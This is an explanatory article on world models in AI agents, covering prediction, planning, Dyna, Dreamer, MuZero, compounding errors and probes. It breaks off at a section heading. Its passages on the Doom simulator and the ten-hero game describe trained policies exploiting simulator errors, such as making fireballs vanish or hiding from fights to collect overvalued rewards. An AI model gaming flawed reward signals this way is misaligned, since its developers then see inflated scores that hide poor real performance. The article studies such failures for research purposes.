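# World models in AI agents: how they are used to predict and plan, and why their failures are hard for people to understand

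## What a world model is and how an agent uses one

A world model is the part of an artificial agent that predicts how its environment will change, especially in response to the agent's own actions. A chess program's world model is the rules of chess, which it uses to work out the position after any legal move. A warehouse robot's world model may be a neural network that estimates where a box will end up when the gripper pushes it. Programmers wrote the chess program's rules and can read them, but the network learned to predict by training on recorded pushes, and the people who rely on the robot may be unable to say what its predictions are based on.

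Researchers do not agree on what "world model" means. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of over 400 works, that computer-vision researchers may judge a world model by how its generated video frames look, while reinforcement-learning researchers, who train programs by reward, ask whether it improves an agent's performance at a task. The reinforcement-learning usage is the one relevant to planning.

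### The loop of observation, prediction and action

An agent and its environment take turns. The environment is in some state. The agent receives an observation, which usually reveals only part of that state, since a camera cannot see behind a wall. The agent combines the new observation with what it has stored from earlier ones and selects an action, and the environment moves to a new state. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes this last step with a transition model, which in its simplest form is:

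P(next state | state, action)

The expression gives a probability for every state that could come next, given the current state and the action. A world model of this kind approximates the environment's true transition distribution, which the agent cannot access directly.

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it has observed. A reward is a number that scores each step, and the value of a state is the total future reward the agent expects from that state under a given policy. A neural network summarises the agent's situation as a list of unlabelled numbers called the latent state. A rollout is a sequence of predicted future states. To produce one, the program gives the world model the present state and a candidate action, feeds the predicted next state back in with the next action, and repeats.

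For example, a robot stands in cell 4 of a corridor with cells numbered 1 to 7. It loses 1 point for each move and none for standing still. Cell 1 has a charger worth 6 points, and cell 7 has one worth 10. The door between cells 5 and 6 is shut today, so a robot that pushes against it from cell 5 stays there. The door was always open during training, so the robot's model gives P(6 | 5, right) = 1, but the true probability is now 0. The robot compares two plans of three moves each.

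| Move | Left plan, predicted cell | Right plan, predicted cell | Right plan, actual cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Total reward | 6 − 3 = 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0 − 3 = −3 |

The robot goes right and loses 3 points, whereas the left plan would have earned 3. Its model had five of the six transitions correct.

A small error in a world model can change the agent's choice when a larger one doesn't. Suppose the door is open on a fraction p of days. The right plan is then worth 10p − 3 on average, which beats the left plan only if p is above 0.6. If the model estimates p at 0.65 when the true value is 0.55, the agent chooses the right plan even though the left plan is better. An estimate of 0.95 when the true value is 0.65 is off by three times as much, but the agent still chooses the better plan.

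*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) separates planning at the moment of decision, as the corridor robot does, from planning in the background. In background planning, the model generates simulated experience to train a policy. The trained policy then acts without simulating anything, so there is no rollout to inspect when something goes wrong. Agents that plan at the moment of decision often take only the first action of a plan, then plan again from the new observation. Replanning corrects for drift but doesn't fix errors in the model. From cell 5, the robot's model still predicts 10 − 2 = 8 points for going right and 6 − 4 = 2 for going left, so the robot will keep pushing at the door until something changes the faulty entry.

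Engineers call an agent model-based if it has a separate world model, and model-free if it learns a policy or values directly from experience. These labels describe the agent's design, but a model-free agent may still learn a world model during training. Model-free networks sometimes develop what look like internal maps, and there is a proof that sufficiently general agents must contain a world model.

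### From Craik to learned models

The idea is older than AI. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Craik (1943) proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, which it can use to try out alternatives before acting. For example, a person can design a bridge and know that it will bear a train without building several to see which ones fall. Craik divided the process into translating outside events into symbols, reasoning from these to further symbols, and translating those back into events.

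Craik thought a model need not look like its object. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that combines oscillations of several frequencies into one that follows the height of the tide, but does not otherwise resemble the sea. He also held that any working model must break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates.

Early AI researchers built their models by hand. SHRDLU, a program from the late 1960s, answered questions about blocks on a table by consulting a miniature block world. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025), such models failed in more realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had rejected them altogether.

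Richard Sutton's Dyna, from 1990, learned its model instead. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes a program that alternates between real and hypothetical steps. In a real step, it acts, records the next state and the reward, and updates its world model, values and policy. In a hypothetical step, it picks a state and an action, uses the model to predict the outcome, and updates its values and policy as if that outcome had happened. Sutton tested the program on a maze of 6 by 9 cells with 0, 10 or 100 hypothetical steps for each real one. With 100, it had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip through the maze, whereas with none, it learned only one more step of the route on each early trip, working back from the goal.

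Sutton then changed the maze. When he blocked the learned path and opened a longer one, the original version of Dyna almost stopped earning reward, while two later versions found the way round after about 800 steps. When he instead opened a shortcut and left the old path intact, only the version with a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time found the shortcut. If a model wrongly predicts a clear path, the agent will run into the obstacle and gather evidence against the model. But the agent has no reason to go where its model wrongly predicts a wall, so that error can last indefinitely, and nothing in the agent's behaviour looks like a mistake.

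Dyna stored its model as a table that a person could read, with one entry for each state and action. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) instead trained a large neural network to model the environment and a much smaller controller to act on what that network had learned. Most learned models since then have also been neural networks, so they have no such table for a person to read.

### What the model predicts

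Some world models predict observations, such as the next frame of video. People can watch the output and notice when a cup passes through a table, but they cannot see from it why the network moved the cup. A convincing picture also does not guarantee a useful prediction. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes an "objective mismatch" in which training rewards the model for likely predictions, while its users judge it by the decisions it supports. As a result, a model that uses its capacity on striking but irrelevant detail can be less useful to a planner than a less accurate model that represents what is relevant to the decision.

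Other models predict a latent state instead of an image. An encoder turns the history of observations into this state, which is a set of numbers, and the model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. Zhu warns against equating the latent state with the true state of the environment, because the two need not correspond one to one. Accurate predictions don't even guarantee that the latent state contains any information about the environment. If an encoder outputs the same numbers in every situation, the next latent state is perfectly predictable but useless for choosing an action. Designers therefore add other training targets, such as reconstructing the observation or predicting the reward.

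Many different sets of numbers could meet those targets equally well. An engineer could scramble a latent state by any reversible rule, and if the next layer of the network undid the scrambling, every prediction would be the same. The training objective therefore does little to make the network use one number for the door and another for the distance to the charger.

A third design, used by the game-playing program MuZero, trains the model only on the quantities a planner uses, mainly reward and value. Such a model can discard anything that doesn't affect future reward. Two corridors with different furniture but the same penalties and chargers could share a latent state, while two scenes that look identical to a person would need different states if a door is locked in one and unlocked in the other. Like the tide predictor, the model has to be right only about what it was built to predict,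 which here does not include appearance.

### How small errors grow

Developers commonly train a model to predict one step ahead. In a rollout, every step after the first starts from the model's previous prediction instead of an observation. Suppose a model predicts each transition correctly 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and a rollout that has gone wrong never recovers. The chance that the whole rollout is correct after n steps is then 0.95^n, which is 77% after 5 steps and 49% after 14.

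For quantities such as position or speed, what counts is the size of the error. Let each prediction add an error of at most ε, and let the dynamics multiply any existing error by at most L. After H steps the total is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)).

If L is greater than 1, the error bound grows roughly like εL^H/(L − 1), as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it. If ε is 5% of the quantity's range and H is 14, the bound is 70% of the range when L = 1 and 140% when L = 1.1, which gives a planner no useful information. When L = 0.8, the bound is 24%, and it would stay below 25% however long the rollout.

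Experiments support this division. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) trained networks on a simulated system whose stability they could adjust. When the system was stable, the error soon levelled off. Accuracy fell quickly as the system approached instability, and once it became unstable, the error grew too fast to plot. The system's dynamics affected the error more than any choice they made about the network or its training. The 49% figure therefore suits environments where a mistake persists, such as a wrong turn in a maze. It would be too pessimistic for the temperature of a room with a thermostat, where a wrong guess about the present hardly affects the forecast for an hour later.

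Designers limit compounding errors by keeping rollouts short, replanning often, or penalising plans for which several separately trained models predict different outcomes. They also have to account for model exploitation, in which a planner searching for high predicted reward tends to find plans whose reward the model overestimates. Compounding also makes failures harder to explain afterwards, because a failure may result from 14 slightly inaccurate predictions rather than a single bad one.

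### Probes and causal interventions

Latent states carry no labels, so researchers have to test what is in them. They can do this by training a probe, a small classifier or regressor, often just a weighted sum, that predicts a chosen quantity from a network's internal activations. For a corridor robot with a neural network, an engineer would record the activations in several thousand situations, note whether the door was open in each, fit the probe to some of the records and test it on the others. If the probe predicts well on the test records, the activations carry information about the door.

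Information that a probe finds in a network may have come straight from the input. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) count a representation as learned only if no equally simple function could read the same information off the raw data. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough map of geography and social relations, so a probe that finds geography in a language network may have found something the network did not work out.

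A successful probe also does not show that the rest of the network uses the information the probe reads. Li and colleagues discuss a network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, as well as the best systems built for that purpose at the time. Later work questioned whether the unit contributed much to the network's predictions, and Li and colleagues say this is still unclear.

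An engineer can check this with a causal intervention, overwriting the activations so that the probe reads "shut" instead of "open" and leaving everything else alone. If the robot then turns left, its choice depends on that part of the latent state. If it still goes right, either the decision does not use the information the probe found, or the network holds a second copy elsewhere, so a negative result needs more careful interpretation than a positive one.

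Even together, the two methods can fail to show that a network has a world model in the sense of a transition model. Li and colleagues set criteria for how a network represents the present state, and explicitly leave the effects of actions to later work. They argue that good performance can't replace examining the network's internals, because a large enough lookup table could predict every position in noughts and crosses without containing anything worth calling a model of the game.

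### Failures that observers cannot explain

The corridor robot's mistake is easy to explain. Its model predicted that the door would be open, but it was shut. A failure is opaque when observers cannot state its cause in the categories they use. Opacity therefore depends on the observer as well as the machine, and the same crash may be clear to the engineer who built the system but baffling to the passenger. Opacity can arise from four sources.

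The model may be wrong, and its errors are harder to find in a large network than in a table of six transitions, where anyone can find the bad entry. An error in a large network may appear only for an odd combination of light, speed and angle that no engineer thought to test, or it may build up over a long rollout. Comparing predictions with outcomes will show that the model erred, but not always what caused the error.

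An agent can misuse an accurate model. Suppose the robot has a perfect model but looks only two moves ahead. It cannot reach either charger in two moves, and every plan that involves moving has a predicted total below zero, so it stands still until its battery runs out. An engineer who checked each prediction would find no errors.

The model may also make accurate predictions using concepts that people don't have. Suppose the network has learned to predict whether the door is about to close from a certain mixture of draught, motor hum and time of day. The robot turns back in front of an open door, but this time the door stays open. The engineer can find the number that made the robot turn back but has no word for what it measures. This is an ontology mismatch, meaning that one party's categories have no simple counterpart in the other's. Probes offer limited help because a researcher has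 to choose which quantity to look for before training one.

Finally, people may misunderstand the agent. An engineer who has watched the robot stop at doors for a month may assume that it has a camera, when it has only a bumper and a wheel counter. If the robot then rolls into a glass pane that the bumper does not register, the engineer will look for a fault in its vision. More training data can correct a wrong world model, but it will not fix a planner that looks too few moves ahead or correct the engineer's misunderstanding of the robot.

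## Agents trained inside a learned simulator

Background planning can replace an agent's practice in the real environment altogether. Developers want this because real practice can be slow, expensive or dangerous. Learned models can also run faster than many conventional training environments, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out.

Sutton's Dyna mixed imagined steps with real ones in a small maze. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to play a video game using only a neural network's predictions of the game. Later work on learned simulators builds on that experiment, which also produced an early and much-cited case of model exploitation.

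### Training inside a simulated Doom

Ha and Schmidhuber's agent has three parts, which they trained one after another. They first recorded 10,000 games in which the agent acted at random.

The first part, V, compresses images. An encoder reduces each frame to a short code z, which for Doom was 64 numbers, and a decoder approximates the frame from the code. Training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt frames.

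The second part, M, predicts the next code. It is a recurrent network, meaning that it carries a memory h from one step to the next. From the current code, the action and the memory, it estimates

P(next z | action, z, h).

M outputs a probability distribution because the same situation can continue in different ways. The distribution is a mixture of several bell curves, so one curve can represent a monster firing and another the monster waiting.

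The third part is the controller, C, which computes each action as a weighted sum of the numbers in z and h. In the Doom experiment it had 1,088 weights, compared with about 6.1 million in V and M together. Ha and Schmidhuber trained it with an evolution strategy, which tries many sets of weights and generates new ones close to those that scored best. The method needs only the total score of each game.

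They first tested the parts on a car-racing game. The controller practised in the real game, and the world model only supplied its inputs. With the image code alone, the car wobbled and averaged 632 points. With M's memory added, it averaged 906, just above the 900 that counts as solving the game. M's memory therefore carried useful information about what was coming, although the controller never simulated a future.

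In the Doom task, monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. An average above 750 counts as solving it. Ha and Schmidhuber trained M to predict the player's death as well as the next code, so M could serve as a simulator. M generated a code, the controller, C, chose an action, and this repeated until M predicted death. They then moved the trained controller to the real game.

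In early runs, the controller found a way of moving that, in some games, stopped the simulated monsters from firing. In others, it moved in a way that made fireballs vanish as they formed. These movements don't have those effects in the real Doom, but M had learned only from random play, and its predictions were wrong in the situations they led to. The controller also received M's memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state.

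To address this, they made the simulator less predictable. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the program samples from M's distribution. At a low temperature, it nearly always picks the most likely continuation, and at a high one it picks unlikely ones more often. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games. The figures after ± show how much scores varied between games.

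| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in real Doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

The two controllers with almost perfect simulated scores did slightly worse in the real game than a player acting at random, who survives 210 steps. At a temperature of 0.10, the sampler never selected the curve in which fireballs appear, so the monsters never fired, whatever the player did, and the controller needed no trick to survive. At higher temperatures, a trick that relied on one precise mistake in M stopped working reliably, and the controller had to learn to dodge. Above 1.15, the simulator was too chaotic for the controller to learn as much, though the one trained at 1.30 was more consistent.

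Ha and Schmidhuber could not have found the best temperature from the simulated scores. Those scores fall steadily down the table, so anyone choosing by them would have picked 0.10. They had to test the agents in the real game to find that 1.15 was best.

The successful simulator was also far from accurate. M could not keep track of how many monsters were in the room, but the controller's skill still transferred because dodging fireballs doesn't require an exact count.

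### Dreamer: short rollouts from real situations

Random play was enough to record a useful sample of one room in Doom. In a larger game, a random player never reaches most of what matters, so the model never learns about it. For such cases, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed repeatedly letting the improved agent play the real game, retraining the model on what the agent finds, and training the agent in the new model. The Dreamer agents work this way.

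In Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the third version, DreamerV3, consists of a world model, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates value. All three learn at the same time while the agent collects experience. The latent state has two parts, a memory h and a code z for the current observation. At each step, the world model updates its memory:

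h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

Here a is the action. An encoder then takes the new image and produces a code, z_t, while a second network predicts z_t from the memory alone. Training brings the prediction and the code closer together. Once the predictions are good, the model can run without images by using each prediction in place of the code.

Other parts of the network predict the reward and whether the game continues, and rebuild the image from the code. Rebuilding the image forces the code to keep information about it. Training also stops pushing the code to be more predictable once the prediction is close enough.

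To train the actor, the program takes a latent state from recorded experience and imagines 16 steps from there. Starting from states the agent has really reached was already part of the original Dreamer, described in *Dream to Control* (2019). Since 16 steps are too few to include most distant rewards, the critic estimates what will follow. The program combines predicted rewards and critic estimates into a return, working backwards from the last imagined step T:

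R_t = r_t + γc_t[(1 − λ)v_t + λR_{t+1}], with R_T = v_T

In this formula, r is the predicted reward, v is the critic's estimate, and c is 1 if the game continues and 0 if it ends. The discount factor γ is 0.997, so later rewards count slightly less. λ, which is between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the rest of the rollout and the critic's estimate at that step.

For example, suppose a rollout has three states, no predicted rewards, and critic estimates of 2, 4 and 10. To keep the sums simple, let γ = 1 and λ = 0.5. The return from the last state is 10. The return from the middle state is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. The return from the first state is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5. Because 4.5 is higher than the critic's estimate of 2, the critic raises its estimate for the first state and the actor becomes more likely to repeat the first action.

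Every number on the right-hand side comes from a network. If the 10 is wrong, the same sum carries the error back to the first action. DreamerV3 limits the effect of such errors by starting imagined sequences from real states, keeping them short, continually collecting new experience, and training the critic partly on recorded rewards.

DreamerV3, published in *Nature* in 2025, used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, including robot control and Atari games, and outperformed specialised methods. It was also the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human recordings or a staged course of easier tasks. These results don't establish that DreamerV3's latent dynamics match the environment. Other researchers have tested that separately.

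Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned from a fixed set of Minecraft recordings and collected no new experience in the game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first trained the world model to predict video. They then trained the agent to copy the recorded actions and predict rewards, and finally improved it by reinforcement learning inside the model. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without practising in the game. It used one hundredth as much data as VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent.

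An agent that never practises in the real game can't discover that a trick it learned in the model fails there, so it matters more to limit what the agent learns in the model. During the last phase of training, Dreamer 4 keeps a frozen copy of the policy that imitates the recordings and penalises the new policy for moving far from it. This makes the agent less likely to reach situations that the recordings don't cover. Dreamer 4 also hides the agent's current task from the part of the network that predicts the future. Otherwise the model might learn that players looking for diamonds tend to find them, and predict diamonds whatever the agent did.

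### When a model ranks two policies the wrong way round

The corridor robot went right because its model ranked the two plans in the wrong order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns this kind of reversal into a definition. Let J_T(π) be the value of policy π when the transition model T determines what happens. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

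J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

If T is the real environment and T′ the world model, then π is really better but looks worse in the model.

An example adapted from one of the paper's proofs shows how large a reversal can be. A robot earns 1 point for each step it stays on a platform and nothing after it falls off. One policy always crawls and the other always walks. In reality, crawling is safe and walking carries a 10% risk of falling at each step, but the model assigns the 10% risk to crawling and no risk to walking. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that never falls earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A robot with a 10% risk earns 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.26, on average.

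| Policy | Value in reality | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Always crawl | 10 | 5.26 |
| Always walk | 5.26 | 10 |

No probability in the model is wrong by more than 0.1, but a robot trained in it will walk and lose almost half its reward. If the risk is only 1%, walking is really worth 9.17 and the robot loses little by choosing it. But if the discount factor is also raised to 0.99, crawling is worth 100 and walking only about 50. The model's error is ten times smaller, but the robot still loses about half its reward because rewards ten times further ahead now count.

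The paper's main theorem shows that such a reversal always occurs for some pair of policies, except in two cases. The first is when all the policies have the same value under one of the transition models, which is nearly true of the Doom simulator at a temperature of 0.10. The second is when the two models rank every pair of policies identically. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and actions, and that the policies under consideration include some policy together with every policy that differs from it by small changes in its action probabilities.

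The proof relies on how value changes when a policy changes slightly. If some small change raises value in the environment and lowers it in the model, then a step in that direction and a step in the opposite direction give two policies that the environment and the model rank in opposite orders. If no such change exists for any policy, the two rankings must agree completely. A model whose ranking is even slightly wrong must therefore reverse at least one pair of policies, so its errors can't all be harmless ties. The result still holds if the set contains only policies close to the best, or only policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state.

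The theorem does not say that training will find the reversed pair, or that the difference will be large enough to matter. The paper therefore adds a second result, which ignores reversals smaller than a tolerance ε. It measures the model's error by δ, the largest gap between real and predicted probabilities for any state and action. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead the agent cares about. With rewards between 0 and 1, no reversal can exceed ε in both the environment and the model as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

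H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, this safe horizon is 11 steps. DreamerV3 imagines 16 steps, but its critic estimates rewards far beyond them, and its discount factor gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps. For that horizon, the formula would require δ to be about 0.0003, even with a tolerance of a tenth of the highest possible value. Developers of an agent that learns from images cannot verify such a figure, because δ covers every state, including unvisited ones.

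DreamerV3's results suggest that ordinary training rarely comes close to this worst case. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) gives a related bound, which splits the gap between imagined and real returns into one part due to wrong transitions and one due to wrong reward predictions. The bound held in all 525 test cases, but it too was loose, at about 65 times the actual gap in the median case. If the reward model is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, then with DreamerV3's discount factor the return can be wrong by up to 3.3, even if every predicted transition is correct.

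### A ten-hero game learned in simulation

The theory leaves open what happens when an agent trains for a long time in a complicated simulator. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) tested this on a battle game between two teams of five heroes, called radiant and dire. The game has 206 units, including towers and computer-controlled soldiers, and lasts up to 6,000 time steps. One policy controls all five heroes on a team. Its opponent was the trained network that comes with the game.

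Kieto's world model represents each unit by labelled quantities such as position, health and the time until it can use an ability again. It learned movement, fighting and damage from recorded games, while hand-written rules controlled other events, such as when new soldiers appear. The policy was trained only inside this model, in episodes of 1,400 steps, compared with 16 in DreamerV3. Real games were used to collect recordings for retraining the model and to test each new policy, but their rewards were never used to update the policy's weights.

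The best policy won 421 of 600 real games as radiant (70.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 66.4% to 73.7%) and none as dire. The game heavily favours radiant, which always wins when the opponent plays itself. This advantage alone does not explain the 70%, because an untrained policy won none of its 300 radiant games. The trained policy was still much weaker than the opponent, and needed about 5,540 steps for a game that the opponent finishes in about 2,270.

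A policy trained in the simulator with short episodes and the game's ordinary rewards won no real games. Long episodes, a reward for winning, more computing power and a smaller reward for experience points raised its win rate to 33.7%. The simulator had been giving out too many experience points, which heroes collect to grow stronger. Retraining the model continuously on the policy's latest games coincided with a rise to 53.0%, and two further changes to the training coincided with a rise to 70.2%. Kieto ran these stages as separate experiments, so the differences between them are only rough estimates of what each change contributed.

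Those last two changes were a response to repeated collapses in performance. In two earlier runs, the policy climbed to about 30 wins in 60 real games, then dropped to between zero and eight within four to six updates. Lowering the learning rate did not help. The policy was learning to stop fighting, because heroes who stayed out of fights in the simulator avoided the penalty for dying and kept collecting experience, which was rewarded too highly. In real games, these heroes no longer won before time ran out.

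Nothing Kieto measured in the simulator gave a clear warning of the collapses. During one of them, the correlation with real wins was 0.23 for simulated reward, 0.16 for simulated deaths and −0.10 for simulated towers destroyed, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Kills and deaths in the real game had correlations of 0.84 and 0.82 with wins, because both fell as the heroes stopped fighting. These figures come from a single run, so the exact values may not hold for other games.

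If a simulator overestimates the reward for hiding, the predicted reward rises as the heroes learn to hide, so the graph that a developer watches has the same error as the policy's training and doesn't reveal it. Checking the model against recorded games may not reveal the error either, because the policy now reaches situations that are rare in the recordings. On the kind of games Kieto's original model was trained on, 71% of the tower falls it predicted were correct. On games played by the final policy, 29% were correct, and the model predicted 1.79 times as many falls as happened. Its estimates of the heroes' health 200 steps ahead were worse than assuming that nothing would change.

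Retraining the model on the policy's own games corrected much of this. Predicted tower falls dropped to 1.16 times the real number, and the average error in a hero's position after 200 steps fell from 22.8 cells to 9.7. To test how much the better model helped the policy, Kieto froze the old and retrained models and continued training the same policy in each. After 40 updates, the policy won 49.0% of its real radiant games with the old model and 58.2% with the new one. The confidence interval for this gain of 9.2 percentage points is 3.5 to 14.7, so it is fairly clear that the new model helped, but uncertain by how much.

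The other two changes removed the penalty for dying and tied the policy to an anchor, the version with the best record in real games so far. In a separate test, removing the penalty only delayed the collapse by about ten updates, while an anchor prevented it. The anchor works like Dreamer 4's frozen copy, except that Kieto replaced it whenever a new policy did clearly better in real games. Deciding which policy to keep took most of the project's roughly 46,000 real games. A robot that can injure people could not be given that many real trials.

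Disagreement between separately trained predictors, which was not among Kieto's signals, might be an easier warning to obtain. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) uses it in an agent that plans when it has to choose an action, lowering the scores of imagined plans on which several value estimates differ widely. This helps where the predictors have little data and guess differently. But predictors trained on the same recordings can also make the same mistake, and then a plan that exploits it receives no penalty.

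Because the simulator's state had labels, Kieto could trace its faults. A debugging tool started the real game and the simulator from the same position, gave both the same actions, and compared them unit by unit. Even after retraining, the simulator produced only 17% as many stuns (attacks that briefly disable an enemy) and 42% as many hero deaths as the real game. The policy's habits matched these gaps. It seldom stunned an enemy before a kill and lost 3.3 heroes for each one it killed.

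Kieto infers that the policy learned only the parts of the game that the simulator represented well. The evidence is incomplete, because the policy already played in much the same way before the continuous retraining began, and nobody has yet corrected the simulator's stuns to see whether the policy's habits change. Even the comparison would be harder in a model like DreamerV3's, because its latent state has no entry for a stun. A researcher would first have to find out how the network represents one, if it does at all.

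## MuZero and DreamerV3: good decisions from inaccurate models

Kieto's agent stopped winning when its policy came to depend on errors in the simulator. Other agents perform very well even though their models' predictions diverge from what happens in the environment within a few steps. A well-studied example is MuZero, which DeepMind built to play board games and Atari video games. Its model learns only the quantities that planning uses.

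### MuZero's three functions

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero from three functions, each a neural network. The representation function h turns the observations so far into a latent state. The dynamics function g takes a latent state and a candidate action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction function f takes any latent state and estimates its value and a policy prior, which gives each action a probability before any search. At imagined step k:

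s_0 = h(observations)

r_k, s_k = g(s_{k−1}, a_k)

p_k, v_k = f(s_k)

To train these functions, the program takes a stretch of recorded play, applies g five times with the actions the agent took, and compares each prediction with the record. The predicted reward should match the reward received. The value should match the final result in board games and, in Atari, the rewards of the next few steps plus an estimate of the rest. The prior should match the actions that the search favoured. The training never compares a latent state with the board or the screen.

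MuZero chooses its actions by Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible futures from the current latent state. Each simulation follows actions down the tree until it reaches a future that is not yet there. It computes that latent state with g, estimates its value with f, and updates the average value of every action on the path. At each branching point, the search takes the action with the highest score:

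Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value found so far for action a, p(a) is its prior probability, n(a) is how often the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries across all actions at that point. The factor c is about 1.25 in small searches. The second term favours actions that have a high prior or few tries. After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in Atari, MuZero picks each action with a probability that depends on how often the search tried it.

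At Go, chess and shogi, MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that used the actual rules. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues let the trained program search for up to 10 seconds a move, about 100 times longer than in training, and it still did as well as a search with a perfect model. In Atari, longer searches helped much less, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations.

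### Value equivalence

Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the aim of this kind of training as value equivalence. From the same starting state, a sequence of actions should earn the same total reward in the model as in the environment. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives a more general definition based on the Bellman update, which estimates what a state is worth by looking one step ahead. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to every state, the update is

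(T_π v)(s) = E[r + γv(s′)].

Here r is the reward and s′ is the next state when the agent follows π from s, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over chance events. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out that a model can meet this condition while ignoring anything in the environment that is irrelevant to the task.

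For example, a cleaning robot may be in a kitchen or a bedroom. In both rooms, driving forward takes it to a dock, which earns 5 points and ends the episode. The rooms look nothing alike, but a model can give them the same latent state and still predict the right reward for driving forward. An engineer who probed that latent state could not tell which room the robot was in.

Now suppose that turning left earns nothing in the kitchen, but in the bedroom it sends the robot down a staircase and loses 20 points. For a policy that always drives forward, the merged model is still value equivalent to the environment. A policy that turns left half the time is worth 2.5 points in the kitchen and −7.5 in the bedroom, so the merged model must be wrong about at least one of these values. If the robot has only ever driven forward, nothing in its training will teach the model to distinguish the two rooms.

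### Where MuZero's model is accurate

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether MuZero's training really produces a value-equivalent model. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, which involves balancing a pole on a cart, 30 on the spacecraft game Lunar Lander, and 20 on Breakout, an Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. All three games were deterministic, so running a sequence of actions in the game gives its exact total reward. For a sequence of h actions, He and colleagues measured the error

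|Σ γ^k r_k − Σ γ^k u_k|, for k from 0 to h − 1,

where r_k is the real reward and u_k the reward that the model predicts. To evaluate a policy, they averaged the gap between real and predicted totals over the action sequences it would produce.

They began with the policy that had collected the training data, for which the model should be most accurate. The error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily up to the longest horizons they tried (10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, 5 in Breakout). MuZero had trained on rollouts of those lengths, so its model was not fully value equivalent even for its own policy.

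He and colleagues then evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other games. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error for it. They also used models saved at one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage, and early models of Cart Pole and Lunar Lander were very inaccurate for the later policies. If an agent's model underestimates the value of a better policy, the agent will not find that policy by searching the model more deeply.

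The policy prior keeps the search away from much of this error. Suppose a search has found that one action is worth 0.5 and has not tried a second action, whose Q is set to 0. If the second action has a prior probability of 0.01, its bonus is still below 0.4 after 800 simulations, so the search never tries it. With equal priors over four actions, the search would try it after about five simulations. The prior is trained to match the agent's past choices, and the model is most accurate for those choices. In a Cart Pole agent that had trained for 2,000 steps, the model's errors were smaller along the paths the search took with the learned prior than along those it took with equal priors.

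To test the model without this guidance, He and colleagues gave every action an equal prior. They also replaced the learned value estimates with random rollouts in the model, so that good value estimates could not make up for a bad model. The search then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It had some success in Cart Pole, but much less than the same search with the real game as its model. With the learned prior restored, searching improved modestly on the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

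He and colleagues speculate that the model helps MuZero mainly by giving it a better way to represent values and policies, and does little to help it find new plans. Their evidence comes from three games that need less lookahead than Go. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that long searches in the learned model improved play. In any game, though, steering the search away from unlikely actions also makes it overlook good unusual ones. Someone who watches only the agent's play will also rarely see the model's worst errors.

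### How search copes with wrong values

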